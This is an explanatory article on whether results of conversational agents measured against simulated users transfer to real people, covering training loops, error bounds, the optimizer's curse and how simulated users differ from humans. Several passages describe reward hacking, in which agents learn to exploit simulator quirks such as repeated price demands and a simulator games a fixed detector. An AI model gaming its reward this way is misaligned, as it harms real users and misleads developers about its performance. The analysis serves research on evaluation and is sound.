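# Whether conversation outcomes measured with simulated counterparts transfer to real humans

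## Simulated counterparts, conversation outcomes and what transfer means

A conversational agent is a program that talks with someone to get something done, such as agreeing a price, teaching a pupil to solve an equation or rebooking a flight. Most current agents run on large language models, which are neural networks that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers often train and compare these agents using the outcomes of their conversations, such as the price agreed, whether the pupil solved the equation or whether the flight was rebooked. In much of this work, a second program rather than a person plays the buyer, the pupil or the passenger.

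An agent's counterpart is the person or program it talks with. A program in that role is a simulated counterpart, or simulator. A score earned against a simulator matters to the extent that it predicts something about real people, and researchers call this transfer. Roboticists have long worried that what robots learn in simulation may not transfer to the real world, a problem they call the sim-to-real gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to conversation.

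### Why developers simulate people

The main reason for using simulated users is reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more, over a great many tries. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) reports that even a trivial spoken booking system had more than 100,000 combinations of dialogue state and possible action, while the recorded collections of the time held about a thousand annotated dialogues. A larger archive would not have been enough either, because a program that learns only from recordings can evaluate only the moves that earlier systems made. With a simulator, it can try a move that nobody has recorded and get a response.

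People could supply those responses too, but *SimulatorArena*, a benchmark for simulated users, points out that studies with people are costly, slow and hard to reproduce. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) add that simulators are safer, because an agent behaves badly early in training and a simulator spares people from exposure to that behaviour.

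### One training loop, step by step

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a maths tutor without human pupils. Each round starts with one maths problem that has a known numerical answer. A tutor model and a student model then talk for at most 16 turns. Either the student opens with an attempt at the problem or the tutor speaks first, chosen at random. When the tutor ends the conversation or the turns run out, the training software computes one reward for the whole exchange, based largely on whether the student model can now solve the problem.

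The two models have eight such conversations about the same problem, which differ because both models generate their words partly at random. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each conversation's reward with the rewards of the others in the group. It then makes the tutor's words from the better conversations more probable and those from the worse ones less probable. The updated tutor is used for the next conversations.

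This loop changes the tutor's policy, its rule for choosing what to say next given the conversation so far. The loop uses an outcome reward, a training signal computed from how the conversation ends, to make that change. The student model stays the same because the update leaves out its turns. A simulator whose behaviour does not change as the agent learns is called a static simulator.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) states the general aim of such training as choosing the agent's parameters θ to maximise the average of R(c, τ), where c is the task, τ is the complete conversation and R is the reward. The average is over conversations that the agent and the simulator produce together, so changing the simulator can change which policy is best. In reinforcement learning terms, Suh and colleagues call the user the environment's transition function, because the user's reaction determines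 which situation the agent faces next.

### Kinds of simulator

Eckert and colleagues proposed the first statistical user model for this purpose in 1997. It picked the user action that most often followed the system's last action in recorded dialogues. The simulated user had no goal to keep its answers consistent. In an example from Schatzmann and colleagues' survey, a simulated traveller flying from New York gives New York as the destination. Later models gradually fixed this. Levin and colleagues allowed only sensible pairs of question and answer. Scheffler and Young gave the user a fixed goal, but had to map every possible path through the dialogue in advance. Pietquin made the probability of each user action depend on the user's goal and on a simple memory of what the user had already mentioned.

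*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007) describes the best-known rule-based simulator, meaning one whose moves follow hand-written rules. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave the simulated user a goal, such as finding the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer, and an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say. The simulated user takes its next utterance from the top of the stack. If the system offers a wine bar, a rule adds a correction to the top, and the user rejects the wine bar in its next turn. The simulated user and the system exchange coded dialogue acts, such as inform(drinks=beer), rather than ordinary sentences. The team trained a tourist-information system on 60,000 simulated dialogues and then tested it with 40 people, who got a correct recommendation in 145 of 160 dialogues.

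Language models removed the need for the code. One early use of neural models was self-play, in which copies of the agent play both sides. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) first trained a model to imitate human bargainers, then had it practise against a copy of itself. They kept the copy fixed because the pair drifted away from human language when both sides learned.

A prompted simulator is a general language model instructed to play a particular person. Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, uses short briefs to tell GPT-4 which customer to play. In one, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions, and who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Prompted simulators are popular because they require no human data and little work.

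Training a user model takes more work. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models that learn to write the user's half of a conversation, rather than the assistant's half that chatbots learn. Suh and colleagues built their user model from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Phan and colleagues added people's reports of why they had sent each message and how they took the reply.

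Older kinds of simulator still have some advantages. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that anyone can inspect why an agenda-based simulated user acted as it did, though building one takes domain knowledge. Neural models learned from data are opaque and need enough data to learn from. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders simulators built on language models from cooperative users with a clear task to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones.

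### Who or what computes the outcome

In negotiation a formula can do it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with the reward

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If a buyer has a budget of $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a deal at $35 gives the buyer $15 of the $20 at stake, a reward of 0.75. The reward is 0 if there is no deal and −1 if the buyer offers more than the budget. The seller is a language model that occasionally makes the mistake of offering to sell below cost. The software intercepts these replies because a buyer could otherwise learn to provoke them. Gaining reward through a quirk that real people do not share is called simulator exploitation. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses the corresponding reward for sellers, which is the share they capture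 of the gap between their private cost and the list price.

Tutoring conversations take more steps to score. After each conversation, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues sample several final answers from the student model, and a program calculates the share that match the known solution. This share is the reward, minus a fixed penalty if any of the language-model judges reading the transcript finds that the tutor gave the answer away or was unhelpful. If three out of four answers are correct and the penalty is 0.5, a rejected conversation gets a reward of 0.25 instead of 0.75.

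For customer service tasks, Yao and colleagues check the shop's or airline's records against the one correct final state for each task. The agent scores 1 if the records match and its messages contain the facts the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. In the Mei Davis case, the agent must process the return of the water bottle, change nothing else in the records, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may not be enough for real success, because an agent could process the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

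The database check works the same way with a human customer, so Zhou and colleagues could replace the simulator with 451 people on 165 *τ-bench* tasks without changing the agent or the reward. In the tutoring setup, the student model is the conversation partner, but its exam results also determine the reward, so replacing it with a human pupil changes how the outcome is measured as well.

### Four things "it transfers" can mean

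A claim that a simulated result transfers may mean that scores stay about the same with real people, that agents rank in the same order, that a gain from training also appears with real people, or that the gain lasts. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

In the most literal sense, transfer means that the level of the outcome carries over from simulator to people. The transfer gap is a policy's average outcome with the simulator minus its average outcome with people, and the level transfers when this gap is near zero, which it often isn't. Phan and colleagues report that one fixed agent, built on GPT-5.5, succeeded with 63.6% of real users on *τ-bench* and with 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user, a gap of about 20 points. The gap can also be negative. When two smaller pretrained models played the user, the success rate on the same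 tasks was around 15 points lower than with people. The agenda-based system of 2007 seems to have come closer to a zero gap. Its reward was 20 points for success minus one per turn, and training with the simulator levelled off near 14. The success rate and average length of the human dialogues give about 12.5 on the same scale, if turns count alike in both settings.

Order is a looser requirement. Rank agreement is the extent to which simulators and people put the same agents in the same order, and it can be perfect where the level is badly off. Here are three invented service agents:

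| Agent | Success with simulator | Success with people | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| B | 81% | 58% | 23 points |
| C | 70% | 52% | 18 points |

A company can rely on the simulator to pick the best of the three agents, because A comes first in both columns. But if it promised its clients an 88% success rate, it would fall well short, because A fails one real customer in three. The simulated customers here are easier to serve than real ones by roughly the same amount for all three agents, so the ranking stays the same. How often this holds for real simulators has to be measured.

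Now suppose the developers of C train it against the simulator and its simulated score rises from 70% to 85%. Whether people benefit depends on what happened to the gap:

gain with people = gain with simulator − growth of the gap

If the gap stayed at 18 points, C succeeds with 67% of people and the whole gain carries over to them. If the gap grew to 35, C succeeds with 50% of them, slightly fewer than before training. The ranking is then wrong too, since the simulator places C above B while people do better with B. Good rank agreement among existing agents therefore does not justify training on the same simulator. Nobody chose A, B and C for their simulator scores, whereas training favors whatever raises that score.

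Suh and colleagues tested directly, with 283 people, whether gains made with a simulator carry over to real users. An assistant trained on a prompted simulator earned higher rewards from that simulator, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. When the assistant was trained with a trained user model instead, people preferred it 58% of the time. Some papers report a weaker result, that gains carry over to other simulators. For example, Phan and colleagues found that agents trained on their user model beat agents trained on GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulated users. Such results may still be informative about real users, because in Suh and colleagues' experiment the assistant that failed to improve with people also did poorly with an unfamiliar simulator. They suggest testing across simulators as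 a practical proxy for testing with people.

Whether a gain lasts is a separate question, because most outcome rewards are surrogate outcomes, early results that stand in for later ones that matter more. The simulated pupil in the tutoring loop answers immediately, on the same problem, with the whole conversation still in its input, while a real pupil takes the test weeks later, on a different problem and without the transcript. Similarly, a customer who received a refund may not come back, and a supplier pushed to its lowest price may refuse the next order. The training loop stops when the conversation ends, so the reward can't include anything that happens afterwards.

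## Theoretical reasons why simulated scores can mislead

An agent's score can be badly wrong even when the simulated customer replies almost as real customers do. Small differences in the replies add up over a conversation, and training teaches the agent to exploit whichever differences raise its reward. Most of the theory behind these two problems comes from reinforcement learning, decision analysis and game theory rather than from research on conversation.

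### How small errors add up

Total variation distance is the standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one set into the other. Suppose people accept an offer 50% of the time, refuse it 40% of the time and leave 10% of the time, while the simulator accepts 55% of the time, refuses 40% of the time and leaves 5% of the time. The distance is 0.05, because five percentage points have moved from leaving to accepting, and the other 95% is the overlap.

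Let e be the largest distance between the simulator's replies and people's replies at any point in any conversation. Let T be the number of replies, and let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1. Now imagine the same agent in two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with the simulator. Both counterparts reply partly at random, and linking the two random draws makes their replies coincide as often as the overlap allows, which is at least 1 − e of the time. If the first replies coincide, the agent faces the same situation in both conversations and can make the same next move, so the second replies also coincide with probability at least 1 − e. After T replies, the conversations are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)^T. Identical conversations have the same outcome, and the outcomes of any others differ by at most 1. Therefore

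transfer gap ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T

In tutoring, where the reward depends on a test at the end, the test answer counts as one more reply. The largest possible gaps for a few values are:

| Distance per reply (e) | 5 replies | 10 replies | 30 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

A simulator with an e of 0.05 imitates people closely, but over ten replies it could make a true success rate of 45% appear as 85%. To be sure that the simulated and true rates differ by less than five points over ten replies, a developer would need an e of about 0.005.

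The real gap may be much smaller than the bound, because errors can cancel out or not affect the outcome. But the bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the errors. Suppose a service agent solves the problem of every customer who stays for ten replies. Simulated customers always stay, while 5% of the remaining real customers hang up at each turn. The agent then succeeds with 100% of simulated customers and 60% of real ones, which is exactly the gap of 0.40 in the table. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses a pair of abstract environments built in the same way to prove that its more general bound is as tight as possible.

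The simulation lemma comes from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their algorithm explores an unknown environment and builds a partial model of it, so they needed to know when a policy that does well in the model also does well in reality. They proved that a policy receives nearly the same reward in both if every transition probability and average reward in the model is close enough to the true value. The permitted error shrinks with the square of the number of possible states. In a conversation the state is everything said so far, so there are far too many states for any simulator to meet this condition.

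Later versions of the lemma measure the distance between whole distributions, which removes the number of states from the formula. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proofs still overstate the problem, because they add another e of misplaced probability at every step, even when most of the probability is already misplaced. With an e of 0.05, this gives a maximum gap of 0.50 after ten replies and 1.5 after thirty, although the gap can't exceed 1 for an outcome between 0 and 1. Tracking how much the distributions still overlap instead gives the 0.40 and 0.79 in the table.

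Choosing between two policies doubles the possible error, since the simulator may overrate one and underrate the other. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model can fall short of the true best by up to twice the gap for a single policy. With ten replies and an e of 0.05, an agent would need to lead by 80 points in simulation for the bound alone to establish that it is also better with people.

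### Why the best score is usually too high

Even if a simulator's scores are right on average, the score of the system a developer picks for scoring highest tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses decisions in which someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates contain random error, the chosen option tends to be one whose error was favorable, so its true value is on average below its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

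Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that when the option with the highest estimate is chosen, that estimate is, on average, at least as high as the option's true value. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The best option's estimate is right on average, and its true value is at least as high as the chosen option's.

The effect grows with the number of options. When all options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options.

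Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a service agent in 100 simulated conversations each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. The standard deviation of each score is about 4.9 points, so the best version will score around 72%. Real differences between the options reduce this overestimate, but more slowly than *The Optimizer's Curse* first reported. When three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the winner is still overrated by 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper. The original figure was 0.22.

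The company could shrink the overestimate from about 12 points to about 1 by running 10,000 conversations per version, but this reduces only sampling error. Suppose the simulator also responds more favorably than real people would to some versions and less favorably to others, depending on their style, and these errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. Running more conversations doesn't average them out, so the highest-scoring of 100 equally good versions would still look about 12 points better than it is. An error that all versions share doesn't affect which one the company chooses, because it raises every score equally.

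If the versions are equally good, the company gets an inflated forecast but loses nothing by its choice. It loses more when the simulator's errors favor a worse policy, and training can find such policies even if nobody thought of them.

### Training towards the simulator's errors

In a hypothetical negotiation, a seller has no costs and earns the agreed price if there is a deal and nothing otherwise. Plain bargaining earns an average of $60 with both the simulator and people. If the seller instead repeats a price of $90 until the buyer gives a final answer, the simulator accepts 90% of the time, perhaps because language models tend to give in to repetition, and people accept 50% of the time. Repeating the price therefore earns an average of $81 with the simulator but $45 with people.

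| Policy | Earnings with simulator | Earnings with people | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bargaining | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| Repeating $90 | $81 | $45 | $36 |

Training leads the seller to use repetition, which gains $21 in simulation but loses $15 with people, so the gap between simulated and human results grows by $36.

A test before training would have shown almost no sign of the problem. Suppose the untrained seller repeats its price in 1% of conversations and bargains normally in the rest. It earns an average of $60.21 with the simulator and $59.85 with people, and an ordinary study could not detect a 36-cent difference. But in training, conversations in which the seller repeats its price earn $21 more on average, so each round makes repetition more common until the seller does almost nothing else.

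Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, conclude that a simulator should be judged by its largest gap from reality over all the policies an agent might adopt, not by its average accuracy. A model may be 99% accurate but wrong about one crucial transition, which an agent can learn to visit repeatedly. They treat building a simulator as a contest between a model and an adversary who looks for the policy with the largest gap. In the bargaining example, the adversary would look for something like repetition.

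On this view, many inaccuracies don't matter. Dann and colleagues give the example of static on a background television, which a simulator can leave out if the static doesn't affect rewards. But matching the best attainable score is too weak a test, because two environments can have the same best score and no good policies in common.

The size of a simulator's error is also a poor predictor of how much money the error costs. Repeating $90 earns more than plain bargaining if buyers accept more than two thirds of the time. If real buyers accept 50% of the time, a seller using a simulator that accepts 65% of the time will still correctly choose plain bargaining, despite the 15-point error. A simulator that accepts 70% of the time when real buyers accept 65% is wrong by only 5 points, but the seller will choose to repeat $90 and earn less than with plain bargaining, though just $1.50 less per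 conversation.

### When an equilibrium strategy is safe

In some games, an agent doesn't need an accurate model of people. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side wins whatever the other loses. Under the minimax theorem, as summarised in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), each player in a finite game of this kind has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random, with equal probability for each option, breaks even on average against anyone.

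The guarantee holds because the strategy is the best one against the most damaging opponent, and a person who plays differently can't do more damage. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game in which the agent expects a reward of 3 against a perfect opponent but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake.

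In balanced two-player zero-sum games, well-designed self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, converges to a strategy that does not lose on average against people. Training against a static simulator does not guarantee this. If the simulated opponent always plays rock, the agent learns to play paper every time, and a person can beat it with scissors.

Bargaining is different because both sides lose if they fail to agree. Suppose a seller and a buyer can share $100, and each names the amount they want. Each gets that amount if the two demands total $100 or less, and nothing otherwise. If the seller demands $80 and the buyer demands $20, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only their own demand. An even split is also an equilibrium. If two programs settle on $80 and $20 in self-play and the seller program then meets people who demand $50, the demands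 total $130 and both sides get nothing. A seller can't guarantee anything better than no deal, because the buyer can always refuse.

The same applies when the two sides want the same thing. In Carroll and colleagues' cooperative version of the small game, the agent plays for a payoff of 8, but a human mistake leaves both players with 1. Cooperation also depends on conventions, and there may be countless workable ones, of which people use only a few. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents learning to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with infinite computing power. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained together used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

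Gains can transfer even without a guarantee. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) found that gains from self-play carried over to people in a bargaining game. A simulator can also be useful without being accurate. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, then built a crude imitation of human players from part of these recordings and a second imitation from the rest. The first imitation predicted the second's moves much better than it predicted those of new human players. Even so, in most kitchens the agent trained with the first imitation cooperated better with real people than agents trained through self-play did.

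### When deployment changes people

The gap bound assumes that people's reply probabilities stay the same, but deploying the agent may change how people behave. Buyers who learn that a seller always gives way after the third refusal will refuse three times. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict.

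*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) models agents whose deployment changes their environment. Each policy that a developer might deploy has a separate environment, with its own reactions and rewards. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment that its deployment creates.

Consider an invented shop whose agent handles refunds, either strictly, by asking for proof, or leniently, by believing the customer. The scores, out of 100, depend on which agent the customers are used to:

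| Agent | Customers used to the strict agent | Customers used to the lenient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 65 |
| Lenient | 80 | 55 |

Customers who are used to the strict agent, which asks for proof, rarely make false claims, so its requests mostly waste time. If the shop trains on a perfect simulator of these customers, the lenient agent will score 80 and training will favor it. Once the shop deploys the lenient agent, false claims become common and the score falls to 55, because customers stop behaving the way the simulator correctly showed them behaving under the strict agent.

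Collecting new conversations and retraining doesn't solve the problem here. The strict agent scores higher with the new customers, 65 against 55, so the shop brings it back. False claims become rare again, and the next round of training favors the lenient agent. The shop therefore keeps switching between the two, even though the strict agent scores higher once customers have adapted to whichever agent is in use, 70 against 55.

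Retraining settles if the model's influence on the data is small. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a suitably constrained form of retraining can settle even when the influence is very large, as long as the data contain some stable signal. The theorem is about predictive models, and conversational agents are harder to analyse because their policies also affect which situations come up. Mandal notes that existing guarantees for agents require the environment to change only gradually as the policy changes, an assumption that is hard to verify and may fail when the other side adapts its strategy.

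One way to avoid the assumption is to pick one of several policies at random at the start of each conversation. Mandal proves that such a mixture can always reach a weak, local form of stability, in which no small adjustment would help. It can't always reach the full form, in which no other policy would do better. The analysis also assumes that people react to the policy they meet, so it leaves out shoppers who react to the mixture because they have heard that half of the agents grant refunds without proof.

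### How large the error is and where it lies

None of these results gives a value for e, but a measured transfer gap gives a minimum. The gap of about 20 points that Phan and colleagues found on *τ-bench* would imply an e of at least 0.02 if customers replied ten times per conversation. The largest error could be far greater than that and occur only in rare situations.

Measuring e directly is difficult because two speakers hardly ever choose exactly the same words. Comparing wordings would put e close to 1 for any simulator, which would make the bound useless. Researchers can instead compare kinds of reply, such as accepting, refusing and leaving, but this works only if the agent treats all replies of one kind alike. For example, if the agent offers a discount to customers who sound annoyed, the simulator must sound annoyed as often as people do.

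Where the errors occur matters as much as their size. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) includes a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the largest distance with an average over the situations that the policy reaches in the simulator. In the bargaining example, the simulator's replies to a repeated price are 0.40 away from people's replies. If its other replies are accurate and only the buyer's final answer is affected, the same simulator has an average distance at that answer of 0.004 for the untrained seller and 0.40 for the trained one.

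An error early in a conversation can also distort what comes later. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates response error, a wrong reaction to a given situation, from state-displacement error, which arises because the simulation has reached different situations than a real conversation would. If real customers tend to hang up at the third turn and simulated ones don't, the simulator gives too much weight to situations that few real conversations reach, even if its responses at the eighth turn are accurate.

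Experiments with people can at least show whether simulated scores are too high or too low. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 language-model simulators with human participants and concluded that simulated users create an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. But a comparison with one agent covers only the situations that agent creates. Transcripts collected before training contain few of the situations that training will make common, such as a buyer hearing the same price for the fifth time.

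## How simulated people differ from real ones in conversation

Language models that play customers tend to be wordier, politer and more patient than real customers. Researchers show this by comparing transcripts, without first considering the agent's score.

### Ways of comparing transcripts

One method compares a simulated message with the real one from the same point in a conversation. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) took 2,000 real English conversations from WildChat and gave nine language models the person's opening message and the chatbot's reply. They asked the models to write what the person would say next, using 46 differently worded prompts. They then calculated the correlation between the simulated and real messages on 21 properties, such as length, politeness, punctuation and topic. Correlation ignores consistent differences, so a simulator that always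 wrote three times as many words as the person would score a perfect 1 on length.

The correlations were fairly low, but people did not do much better at the same task. Twelve annotators who had not written the original messages matched the models on vocabulary, meaning and style, and beat them on syntax and on predicting when the person would stop. Guessing a stranger's next message is hard for people too, so a low score doesn't show that a simulator is unlike people in general.

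Comparing whole sets of conversations avoids this problem. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) summarised the task in each of about 1,000 real chatbot conversations, had simulated users pursue the same tasks, and compared the two sets. To compare feedback, the study sorted user turns into kinds such as praise, complaint and no feedback, then calculated the total variation distance between the real and simulated turns. The distance was 0.45 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.28 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. Some of the test conversations come from the same collection as UserLM's training data. These distances are averages over all turns, so they can't be used as e in the gap bound.

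One cheap way to evaluate simulated users is to have a language model rate the user's side of a conversation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), such a judge gave simulated users 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772, partly because its scoring guide favored long conversations with many follow-ups. Developers who relied on this judge could end up choosing simulators for a trait that makes them less like people.

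### Wordy, forthcoming and slow to leave

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 real customer-service conversations with 1,000 simulated ones. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words, and simulated customers wrote 111. Real customers took a median of three turns, and simulated customers took six. However, a quarter of the simulated conversations stopped at exactly eight turns, the most the software allowed, so their lengths partly reflect a limit the researchers set.

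Simulated users can also differ from people when their conversations are about the same length. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated and human users took similar numbers of turns and wrote similar numbers of words per turn. But simulated users said "please", "thank you" or something similar in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often.

Simulated users also tend to say what they need earlier than real people do. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, split each user's task into separate requirements and recorded the turn in which each one appeared. People had stated 56% of their requirements by the end of their first message, while two prompted models had stated 70% to 77%. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a simulated customer who opens with a full name, email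 address, order number and order date, so the agent doesn't have to find out which order it is. A real customer might only ask for help with a return.

Simulated users also rarely end a conversation. In Ivey and colleagues' test, the models continued the conversation between 87% and 99% of the time, and predicted its end less accurately than a coin toss. The same kind of error produced the 40-point gap in the earlier example of customers who hang up.

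Real customers are also more willing to complain. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants wrote "This is ridiculous" and asked why the agent couldn't just waive the fees. Simulators more often change their approach politely. GPT-4o did this in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. The researchers counted these reactions by matching words and phrases across all turns, so the figures are not limited to responses to an agent's mistakes. *TRACER* (2026) also lists excessive cooperation among the reasons simulated customers are recognisable, along with a lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences. It concludes that the weakness is not in high-level reasoning.

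Averages can hide a lack of variety between individuals. Zhou and colleagues score each feature of behaviour as

100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. A simulator in which every customer was polite in exactly 15.3% of turns would score 100, even if some real customers were polite and others curt. Similarly, Gul and colleagues point out that a simulator might convey the whole task in half of its conversations and sound natural only in the other half, which would give it respectable averages but no usable conversations.

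### Training a model on the user's half

For *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the human side of WildChat. They removed near-duplicates, including one template that appeared in 81,196 conversations, and kept about 384,000 conversations. GPT-4o then wrote a general summary of what each user wanted, leaving out details because UserLM-8b could simply have copied a complete summary.

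Each conversation became several training examples. Given the summary and the conversation so far, the model had to produce the user's next message or, after the last reply, a marker that ends the conversation. The team started from a model trained only to predict text, because models already trained as assistants made less natural users.

The trained model, UserLM-8b, predicted real users' words much better than prompted assistants did. On a separate collection of conversations, it had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant model of the same size. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely options. An AI-text detector rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

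When playing the user, GPT-4o also tended to slip back into the assistant's role. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when the simulated user was a prompted GPT-4o and 57.4% when it was UserLM-8b. They regard the lower score as the more realistic estimate, but no people attempted these tasks, so there is no human result to compare it with.

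The results by task suggest that part of the fall in scores may have come from simulated users leaving out necessary information. The score fell from 85% to 46% in maths but only from 70% to 63% in programming. UserLM-8b revealed just 76.5% of the information in the maths problems, while the prompted GPT-4o revealed 97.1%, and a word problem with a missing number may be impossible for any assistant to solve. The overall averages imply that about 20 of the 65 tasks were maths, and these account for roughly 70% of the fall. The researchers also discarded any message over 25 words and prevented the model from ending the conversation, which partly explains why the simulated users wrote short messages and kept going.

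Gul and colleagues developed a successor model, UserLM-2.0, that addresses the missing information. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for conveying the whole task and for writing messages that a detector classifies as real rather than simulated.

| Who writes the user's turns | Requirements conveyed | Words per requirement | Turns that only repeat | Turns that convey no requirement |
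|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 34 | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 80% | 83 | 45% | 4% |
| UserLM-8b | 64% | 204 | 24% | 31% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88% | 59 | 33% | 4% |

The 96% figure for real people is high partly because the team extracted the requirements from their own conversations. The rest of the table is more informative. For example, real users repeat themselves a lot, so repetition alone doesn't show that a user is simulated.

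When the team kept the detector fixed, the simulator learned to exploit it by settling on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably passed as human. Only 11% of this simulator's conversations then passed a broader test of naturalness, in which any one of three detectors had to classify the conversation as real, compared with 42% for a simulator trained with no reward for naturalness. Retraining the detector every 25 steps raised the figure to 72%, but this result depends on which detectors are used. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9% probability of being real, while detectors of this kind gave people's conversations 96%.

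### Why a capable model makes a poor beginner

A simulated student has to get things wrong in the way a learner does. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the difficulty of getting a language model to do this the competence paradox. The model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, and its training has favored giving correct answers and correcting its own mistakes. Telling it to act like a beginner changes what it writes, but the knowledge still influences its reasoning.

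A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one will answer 63 for 82 − 25, instead of 57. A realistic simulation of this pupil would also answer 47 for 71 − 38, but would get 86 − 24 right because both digits of 24 are smaller than the digits above them. It would keep making the mistake until someone explained borrowing.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students behave like this. They gave seven models a problem and a wrong answer that the "student" had supposedly given. The teacher's feedback then addressed the misconception behind that answer, addressed a different misconception, or said only that the answer was wrong. The score is

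(correction rate after relevant feedback) − (average correction rate after the other two kinds)

A student who responds only to relevant feedback would score close to 1. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B, simulating a student, corrected itself 96% of the time after relevant feedback, 94% after irrelevant feedback and 93% when told only that it was wrong, for a score of about 0.02. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.09. Stronger models could coherently explain the mistaken reasoning when asked, but abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected. A tutor practising on such a student would therefore get almost the same results from saying "try again" as from working out what the student had misunderstood.

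The test included no real pupils, though, and some real pupils do fix a careless slip when told to look again. The researchers also didn't tell the models which misconception to simulate. Fine-tuning on invented examples of selective students raised one small model's score by 0.56, so models can learn the behaviour the researchers specified, but nobody has yet shown that real pupils behave that way.

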